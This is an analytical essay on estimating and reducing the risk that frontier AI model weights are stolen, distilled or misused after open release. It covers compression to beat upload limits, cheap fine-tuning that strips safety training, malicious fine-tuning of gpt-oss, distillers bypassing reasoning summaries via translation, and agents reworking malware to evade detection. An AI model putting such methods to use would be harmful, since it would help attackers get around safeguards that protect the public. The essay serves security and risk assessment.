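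A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose there are five leading developers, that each has had weights worth stealing for three years, and that the annual chance of theft is the same for all of them. That gives 15 developer-years without a confirmed theft. If every theft became public, an annual chance above about 18% would be hard to believe, because it would leave less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

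$$(1-0.18)^{15} \approx 0.05$$

If only a fraction $d$ of thefts become public, the upper limit on the annual chance of theft rises to about $0.18/d$, because the calculation limits only the thefts that come to light. Criminals often sell or publish what they steal, or demand money for it. The limit would be about 23% if 80% of their thefts became public, and about 90% if only 20% of thefts by states did. So the lack of known cases is modest evidence against frequent theft by criminals, and almost no evidence about theft by states.

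### From a security level to a probability range

An assessor can make an estimate for each class of attacker in three steps. The first is to estimate the number of serious attempts in a year, $n$. The second is to estimate the chance that one attempt gets the weights, $q$, given the company's security level. The third is to combine them:

$$P(\text{theft}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

The table does this for an imaginary company at about SL3. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to show the method and how wide an honest range might be. For insiders and top-priority state operations, which may not make even one attempt in a year, the table multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds.

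| Attacker | Attempts in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 100 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Criminal groups and corporate spies | 5 | 0.1% to 2% | 0.5% to 10% |
| Insiders with access | 1% to 10% chance of one | 20% to 80% | 0.2% to 8% |
| States, standard operations | 2 | 5% to 30% | 10% to 51% |
| States, top-priority operations | 10% to 50% chance of one | 50% to 90% | 5% to 45% |

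RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can "likely thwart" criminal groups, and the assessor has to decide what number "likely" stands for. Here it means stopping between 98% and 99.9% of attempts. Given the disagreement over the reported ratings, the company may be just below SL3. If it stops only 96% of attempts, the upper estimate of the chance that criminals steal the weights rises from 10% to about 18%.

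The row for insiders depends mostly on how many people have access, so the dispute over the definition matters. Habryka's estimate of a 6% chance that a cloud company would try to steal the weights falls within the assumed range, but it's one person's guess about one kind of insider.

For states, two standard attempts a year seems a modest assumption. The agencies in this class can each run more than 100 such operations a year, and a leading AI company is an obvious target. AI companies seem to expect such attempts. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. A 1% estimate for the chance of success would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission in June that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting around Mythos 5's biological safeguards.

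If the rows are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 1% to 18% for non-state attackers and about 15% to 78% with states included. But the rows are not independent, because one undiscovered flaw could help several kinds of attacker at once. Most of the total also comes from the two rows with the least evidence.

Reporting the rows separately would be better than giving one total, because the harm depends on who has the weights. The rows for criminals and insiders matter most for biological weapons, and the rows for states matter most for cyberattacks.

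Better information would narrow some of these ranges. A company could tell a trusted reviewer how many people can access the weights, how many serious attacks it detected last year, and whether its own testers managed to copy the weights in an exercise. The exercise result would be especially useful because it comes closest to measuring $q$ directly, at least for attackers no better than the testers. It would be less informative about a state with methods the testers don't know.

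Estimates of theft risk can go out of date quickly, even when they use good internal data. The experts RAND consulted judged what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. In its September 2026 case studies, Anthropic found that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A criminal group may now be capable of attacks that the experts expected only from a state. Defenders have the same tools and may find security flaws first, so the overall effect is uncertain. But an assessor who uses the 2024 classes unchanged will probably set the upper end of the range for criminal groups too low.

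## Deciding how much weight security lowers the risk

The wide ranges for theft describe a hypothetical company at about SL3, and a company could have stronger security. If the people who would misuse a model can't get its weights, most of them can reach it only through the API. The API's safeguards then limit what they can get from the model, so mitigated capability is the right figure to report for outsiders. In the sum over access routes, the theft term is then close to zero, and most of the remaining risk comes from API misuse.

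This reply can hold even if security is imperfect. Someone making it can concede that a top state operation might steal the weights, but argue that states need the model least, that an ordinary thief couldn't afford to run it, and that companies can reach SL5 in time for the models that matter most. The logic is sound, so the strength of the reply depends on whether those claims are true and how well the defences work.

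### How the main defences work

Two-person approval protects against a single malicious employee or hacked account. In the version described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account can't reach the weights, but two colluding employees could, and so could someone who broke the software that checks approvals.

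Confined hardware protects the weights while the model is running. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers that each sit in a single facility and run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, and the chip blocks the server around it from reading its memory. A hacker who controls the server would see only encrypted data.

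Commercial chips can't do all of this yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection depends on the server's main processor, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining several individually allowed operations, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If the connection out of the data centre carries at most 10 megabits a second, copying the model takes about nine days:

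$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 9\ \text{days}$$

At 1 gigabit a second, it takes about two hours. The slower connection gives the company more than a week to notice.

A limit on outgoing data that is built into the hardware works even if the attacker controls every computer behind it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

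### What a limit on outgoing data depends on

A thief can shrink a model's file before copying it. Companies need their compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can compress much harder and repair the damage later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to 1.15 bits per parameter. They then retrained the recovered copy on 1 billion tokens (fragments of text), about 0.01% of the original training data. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.6%.

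They also projected that Llama 3 70B might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter. That projection is much weaker evidence because it is based on how closely the recovered numbers matched the originals, not on test scores. The table applies both figures to the trillion-parameter model.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one byte) | 1 terabyte | 9 days | 2 hours |
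| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 32 hours | 19 minutes |
| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 3 hours | 100 seconds |

Brown and colleagues model the thief's chance of success as $(1-p)^T$, where $p$ is the chance of detection each day and $T$ is the number of days the copying takes. If the company has a 10% chance per day of noticing, a thief succeeds about 38% of the time when copying the full file and 87% of the time when copying the compressed 144-gigabyte version. Cutting the rate limit to 100 kilobits a second would make copying the compressed version take 133 days and reduce the chance of success to about one in a million. A company should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest useful version of the model.

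A company selling access to a model has to send out a lot of text, and a patient thief could try to hide pieces of the model's weights in it. If the model writes 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, at 16 bits each, that text comes to 20 terabytes, 20 times the size of the full weights.

The text can be compressed too. Ryan Greenblatt described a way to do this in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The company puts a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary and uses it to predict the stronger model's answer. Only the information needed to correct the predictions has to cross. Greenblatt thought this might, in an optimistic case, reduce the traffic to 0.1 bits per token. The 10 trillion tokens would then take up 125 gigabytes, which is slightly less than the weights at 1.15 bits per parameter but ten times the size of the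 weights at 0.1 bits per parameter.

He estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He isn't a security expert and described the work as preliminary.

Thieves probably can't use most of the outgoing traffic to smuggle weights out, since customers would notice strange answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends checking outputs and allowing messages out only in reply to incoming requests. A company can also keep reshuffling the order of the model's neurons, which doesn't change its behaviour but makes it harder to combine pieces copied on different days.

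None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out, since 144 gigabytes fits on a memory card. The limit also doesn't stop an intruder from staying inside the network and running the model there without filters, which gives them its unmitigated capability until somebody notices. Redwood Research considers this less bad than theft but still capable of causing huge problems.

### Whether a state would keep the weights to itself

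The claim that states need the model least is much weaker for cyberattacks than for known biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation, consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, that used Claude at every stage. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian and European government bodies, using ordinary access to Claude models weaker than Mythos. A spy agency that finds those models useful would presumably want a stronger one with no filters.

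If a state steals the weights, other groups can also get them. The state might share them with contractors or allies, a corrupt official might sell them, or another group might steal them from the state. Something similar happened with hacking tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware a month later.

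Criminals have more reason to publish stolen weights. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the hacking group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the victim to pay. The data were personal and payment records, and the provider may have had no upload limits. But the volume matches the size of the trillion-parameter model, and a gang holding stolen weights could pressure its victim in the same way.

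States do have a good reason for secrecy, since a published model helps their rivals too. An assessor could allow for this with a fairly low chance of onward spread. Suppose non-state attackers have a 10% chance of stealing the weights, states have a 40% chance, and a state thief has a 10% chance of losing control of its copy. The chance that the weights reach non-state actors is then:

$$1-(1-0.10)(1-0.40 \times 0.10) = 13.6\%$$

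So even if states keep their copies secret nine times out of ten, they raise this chance by just over a third, from 10% to 13.6%. An estimate that leaves states out because they don't need help with biological weapons would miss this increase.

### What a thief would pay to run the model

Running a large model takes expensive chips, but a thief can rent them. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the 1-terabyte model with a little working space left over. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, they would cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 for a month of continuous use. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, also has about a trillion parameters, so running a model of this size doesn't require secret expertise.

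A small group wouldn't need a whole month of continuous use to make the dozens of queries that Anthropic expects from a non-expert. It could switch the rented chips off between sessions, and a hundred hours would cost $3,200. A thief who took a heavily compressed copy would also have to pay once for retraining, which needs more hardware. Anthropic has warned that someone with stolen weights could run the model on outside infrastructure and get persistent access without monitoring.

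The hardware argument is stronger for attacks that need many copies of the model at once. A thousand such servers would cost about $23 million a month at the same price, and a cloud company might well notice a new customer renting that many. That would stop most criminals from using the model at that scale, but it would not stop a state.

### When SL5 could be ready

If companies could reach SL5, much of this would matter less. The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, its co-lead Thiergart (2025) set the aim of giving US companies the option of SL5 within three years. Under the March 2026 draft, companies should be able by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Meeting that target wouldn't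 by itself protect any weights, because a company would still have to decide to switch.

Preparation has to start years in advance because the draft requires new buildings and better chips. The buildings would follow standards for facilities that hold government secrets, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices in secure areas. Nobody could enter those areas without an escort, and people with the most access would face intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving their jobs. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough against states, or whether governments would have to help.

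These costs are easier to describe than to estimate. Thiergart warned that dividing up information as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few engineers want to move to remote data centres. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for a research training programme, lists "cost-optimized" designs among the work the SL5 Task Force is still doing with AI companies. Until a company has set aside money for SL5, an assessor shouldn't assume that it will pay for it.

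The timing is also tight. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. SL5 could therefore arrive at about the same time as the models it is meant to protect, or later. It would certainly arrive too late to protect Mythos 5, which can build working browser attacks.

The main difficulty for this reply is that the draft bans connections between the SL5 network and the outside world. The network supports training and internal use and has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5. A model protected by this version of SL5 therefore can't be offered through a public API, so it has no public API users for the filters to restrain. A future design might allow a very narrow connection, perhaps using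 the compression schemes for text, but the assessor should ask for that design and not assume it.

SL5 also doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail. The draft defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states, whereas RAND describes SL3 as likely to stop criminal groups. According to the draft, one of the most capable states would spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation.

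### Distillation copies capability without the weights

Even perfect protection of the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them. In testimony to the US Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) pointed out that distillation is often legitimate. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash.

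Companies that distill models without permission have to hide what they are doing. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory about Chinese AI companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and allege that they have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop reports that the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

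Anthropic has published more detailed figures for the campaigns it detected in 2026:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

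Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself, although it says it did so with high confidence. The numbers have grown quickly since an earlier report, covered by Fox News, in which Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Limits on outgoing data don't help much against distillation because distillers take the answers the company sells. If the average answer in Alibaba's campaign was 8 kilobytes, the campaign took out about 1.2 terabytes, roughly the size of the trillion-parameter model. The company has to catch distillation by other means, such as identity checks and classifiers that look for suspicious patterns. Anthropic also summarises Claude's reasoning before showing it, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Distillers have tried to get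 round this by asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages.

Classifiers and account monitoring don't carry over to a distilled copy. Refusals might, if the training data contains many of them, but whoever trains the copy can filter them out. Anthropic says its safeguards "do not transfer" to distilled models. It also found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training data contains little on those subjects, apparently because the copy learns to reason better in general.

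*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises the opposite possibility, that refusals would make dangerous capabilities in particular harder to recreate. Some evidence supports this. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards interfered. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

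These findings are compatible. Filters can reduce how much dangerous material a distiller collects, so an assessor can give them some credit for making the copy weaker. But they can't restrict how people later use the copy. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. The developer could measure the difference by running its own distillation with a realistic number of filtered answers and testing the resulting model without safeguards.

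A rival can also steal the methods used to build a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to pass on some of these methods. No realistic upload limit would stop that. The thief would still need the chips and data to train a model, so this risk comes mostly from states and large companies.

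### What to require before counting weight security

Weight security can lower the probability of theft but not what a thief could do afterwards. An assessor should therefore keep the capability figure without safeguards in the theft term and change only the probability, provided that the company meets these conditions:

1. It has measured the model without safeguards, since otherwise nobody knows which attackers would gain from stealing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found weight security in 11 of 12 published company policies, and these policies generally call for more of it as capabilities grow.
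2. The security covers every copy of the weights, including those on cloud partners' machines.
3. Independent testers have started with access to the company's network and failed to get a compressed copy out.
4. The company can detect someone running the model inside its own network without permission.
5. The assessment has separate estimates for distillation and for onward spread after a theft by a state.

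For the total risk to depend mainly on API safeguards, the theft term also has to be smaller than the API term. In the earlier example, the API safeguards let through 1 of the 100 units of possible harm. The chance of theft therefore has to stay below 1% if stolen weights reach everyone, or below about 3.6% if most thieves keep their copies private and the average theft causes 28 units of harm.

Those limits apply to the whole period in which a theft would still matter. If that period is three years, the annual chance of theft has to be below about 0.3% to meet the stricter limit, or 1.2% to meet the looser one. The illustrative SL3 company had a 1% to 18% chance of theft by non-state attackers alone, so it would meet the looser limit only at the bottom of that range and wouldn't meet the stricter one.

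Weight theft remains a risk, even after the model is retired, until stolen weights would no longer add much to what people can get elsewhere. This usually happens because open-weight models have caught up or because defenders have closed off the attacks the model could help with. A steady 5% annual chance of theft adds up to 14% over three years. If attackers get better at stealing weights and the chance doubles each year, the total is 32%.

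The risk of weight theft seems likely to rise. McCann (2026), in *AI to Outpace Cybersecurity Systems in “Months”*, reports a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that frontier AI could overwhelm existing cyber defences within months. A company may improve its own defences just as fast, but an assessor should treat any theft estimate as expiring after a few months, or sooner if the company releases a stronger model or moves the weights to a new provider.

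## Testing a model whose weights will be published

Weight security no longer matters once a company publishes a model's weights. The expected harm then depends entirely on what people can do with their copies, including after they modify them. Testing only the file the company plans to upload therefore misses part of the risk.

### Why refusals don't survive release

Language models learn most of what they know early in training, by predicting text from an enormous collection of documents. Refusal training comes later and uses much less data. It changes how the model responds to certain requests, but most of the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier finding that this kind of later training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what the model can already do. Removing the wrapper takes far less work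 than teaching a model biology or hacking.

Removing safety training was already cheap in 2023, and the cost fell quickly. The under-$200 experiment on Llama 2-Chat that Toh and Jain cite is from *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), and it used a single graphics chip. Afterwards, the largest model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its general abilities. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported the same result for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's next model, in 45 minutes and for less than $2.50. The smaller Llama 3 took half an hour on a free online service.

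Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to remove them themselves. The changes that do this for Llama 3 fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An assessor would therefore be wrong to assume that only skilled attackers can get past refusals, since one skilled person can do the work for everyone else.

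Newer models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, searching for the most effective settings each time. They scored how fully and convincingly each model answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. After tampering, every model scored above 0.74, including five with extra defences against it.

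The limit on lost knowledge matters because a retrained model may agree to every request and still be useless. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, some models looked very harmful by this measure but had lost much of the ability needed to give useful help. A low refusal rate alone is therefore weak evidence of danger. The assessor also has to find out how good the answers are and whether an attacker could improve them.

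### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger version to try to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker who had good engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model this good from scratch.

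OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model still did as well on general benchmarks. They then trained it separately for biology and for cybersecurity, the two areas where they thought extra training might produce serious danger.

For biology, the model learned to search the web while it worked on a problem. The training data included public and internal biology questions, browsing tasks, and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. The researchers added the protocols because, in early tests, the model trailed human experts the most at finding such errors.

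OpenAI compared the resulting model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a helpful-only version of its closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which, under its policy, a model can give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. A model that did no better than o3 would therefore probably be below High too.

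| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how, multiple choice) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about making biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (failed experiments, from unpublished protocols) | Worse | Clearly better |

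Scores on the Gryphon test depended on which version of gpt-oss was tested. The version OpenAI planned to publish scored 0 because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored above the human experts, who scored about 20%. It still did worse than the experts at debugging protocols, even with the extra training data.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

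For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must break into a small system and find hidden text. The model had a command line, common security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with the solutions. They then tested it on professional-level challenges it had not seen and on five simulated networks. They compared it only with the ordinary version of o3, which refused 0.7% of the time.

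This training helped very little. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it had hints.

Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding web search. In the cyber tests, gpt-oss had never refused, and web search helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily on those skills, so a little more training on hacking puzzles didn't fix these failures.

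Repeated attempts might help an attacker more. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could build was, overall, no more capable than o3, which was below High. It also added little to the capabilities of models people could already download. OpenAI gave this second point more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do almost nothing to stop misuse after publication.

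### What the gpt-oss study can't show

The study measured what OpenAI could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but the weights remain available to people with better methods. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger version at over 3 million a month. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple supporting software and acknowledge that systems which split work between several agents have done better elsewhere. GPT-4 Turbo's results with Naptime show how much a model's performance can improve with better software, even without retraining.

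Attackers could also use better training data. OpenAI's cyber set was small and contained no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, which gave no improvement. But the models available to generate such solutions are now much stronger, so the same experiment might turn out differently.

A richer attacker than the one in the study could continue the early, text-prediction stage of training, for example with the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues say this might add more than their own method did. The richest attackers matter less to the decision to publish the weights, because a state that can train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch gains little when OpenAI publishes one. The study is weakest for attackers in between, who have tens of millions of dollars to spend but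 no frontier model of their own.

The study may also have overstated the short-term danger, because few attackers in 2025 had OpenAI's training system or the skills of its staff. Its result seems to be a high estimate for ordinary attackers at the time of release, and an increasingly low one for skilled attackers as the years pass.

Nobody can recall published weights, so repeating the tests later only helps with the next release. The first result therefore needs a safety margin wide enough to cover several years of better methods. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also recommend a margin, so that an open model would count as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models.

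### Making safety survive retraining

A developer could try to make the safeguards harder to remove through tamper-resistant training. In one version, TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates several steps of harmful retraining, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that such retraining has less effect. Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful retraining degrade the model's general performance.

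The evidence for these methods is poor. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM and found both susceptible to simple attacks. TAR was also among the defences that failed in TamperBench. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, each a small update to the weights. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, independent testers have found that even the best defences withstand only several hundred. This is probably because developers prepare them for attacks they have thought of, and an attacker can choose a different one.

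Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a finished model, has a similar record. Tse and colleagues cite work in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods, because they had made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

Data filtering starts earlier, by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

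The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by retraining them on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted learning it, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the earlier defences could.

The attack was still cheap. The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get. The harmless stand-in data they used and the related test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would need rarer expertise. That seems right for a small group, but a state laboratory may already have such material.

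Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models answered questions well when the researchers gave them a relevant passage. Another defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds less. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need help understanding the document and working out why an experiment failed.

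OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no sign that gpt-oss knew less biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for technical knowledge but may depend heavily on how the developer does it. The two results don't really conflict, because gpt-oss could still learn from the half of the biology data that remained.

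Filtering has a commercial drawback too. A company that wants one version with virology for vetted laboratories and one without it for everyone else would have to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a way around this at the research company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. It works in four steps:

1. The developer adds a small extra module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject.
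2. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time.
3. When the model trains on ordinary text, the shared weights always learn.
4. To produce a version without virology, the developer deletes the virology modules.

The experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and one training run replaced five. The method did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. This is useful because real training data is rarely well labelled, and a filter that misses a virology paper lets the whole model learn from it.

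The test of resistance was much weaker, however. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, about one six-hundredth as many as in the filtering study. They call this a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover part of the knowledge. They have tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and they don't know how later stages of training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

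| Approach | Retraining it faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 45 minutes on one chip (Llama 3 70B) | Refusals removed |
| Tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps in independent tests | The best methods held up to about this point |
| Data filtering | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Held, unless the attacker also supplied documents |
| Modular training | About 0.5 million tokens | Held about as well as filtering under the same test |

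The last two rows should not be read as a ranking, since nobody has yet put the modular method through the larger test.

### When the knowledge is missing from the weights

If a dangerous capability is truly absent from the weights, the model's unmitigated capability is lower, and an assessor should lower the harm estimate for every access route. In the earlier example, suppose filtering cut the harm of unrestricted access from 100 units to 40. The total would fall from 6 units to 2.4 for the closed model and from 100 to 40 for an open release.

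"Truly absent" is a demanding condition, though. Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject by how far through training an unfiltered model was when it reached the same level. In their first experiment, on children's stories, a model with one topic removed from its training data still scored 0.61, meaning it predicted stories on that topic as well as the unfiltered model had after 61% of its training. Much of that score reflects ordinary English, which no filter should remove. But larger models also learn more from the permitted data. Roland and colleagues note that larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

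A developer can't establish that a large model is safe just by showing that filtering lowered its score. The assessor needs to know how well the model scores after a serious attempt to restore the knowledge, with relevant documents and search tools available. It would be even better to report scores for several retraining budgets, such as $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million. A model effectively still has a capability that $1,000 of retraining can restore, but most of the people Anthropic and Google worry about in biology couldn't restore one that takes $10 million and a team of virologists.

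Cybersecurity knowledge will probably be harder to remove. A model needs much of the same knowledge to fix a vulnerability as to exploit it, so a company that removed everything useful to attackers might be left with a poor programming assistant. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible, with any method, to cleanly separate harmful from useful knowledge in such subjects.

### Whether only the added risk counts

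Many supporters of open release would object that testing should instead measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. On this view, if people can already download a model that gives the same help, publishing another one changes very little, however alarming its test scores look.

This is a good objection, and OpenAI relied on it for gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI also tested a version of gpt-oss with malicious fine-tuning but didn't fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 the same way, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond existing open models. It still found the addition small.

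The reply is that many small additions can make a large one. Suppose each of ten releases raises the capability available to attackers by 5% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet attackers end up with 63% more capability than they started with:

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

Wallace and colleagues warn that, under their own method, a series of releases could gradually bring open models to High or beyond without any one release standing out. They ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

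An absolute limit also has a drawback once one developer has published a model above it. A second developer who holds back a similar model gives up the benefits of release and prevents almost no harm. The marginal argument is right about the second model, but it doesn't justify the first release, and it stops applying as soon as the second model is noticeably better.

The choice of comparison can also hide most of the risk. The right baseline for an open model is what attackers can already get, which means the mitigated capability of closed models and the unmitigated capability of other open ones. Closed models are usually some months ahead of open ones, but attackers can't normally get their full capability. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78%, but ordinary Fable 5 customers could get only about 40%. An open model that scored 75% would seem to add nothing if compared with Mythos 5, but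 it would nearly double what most attackers can get from Fable 5.

One part of Tse and colleagues' framework recommends lighter checks for open models that are well behind the best closed ones. That rule made sense while the best closed models were fairly harmless. But if they can build working browser attacks, a model well behind them could still be dangerous. The framework's own danger thresholds should catch such a model, but only if the developer tests against them before deciding that the model needs lighter checks.

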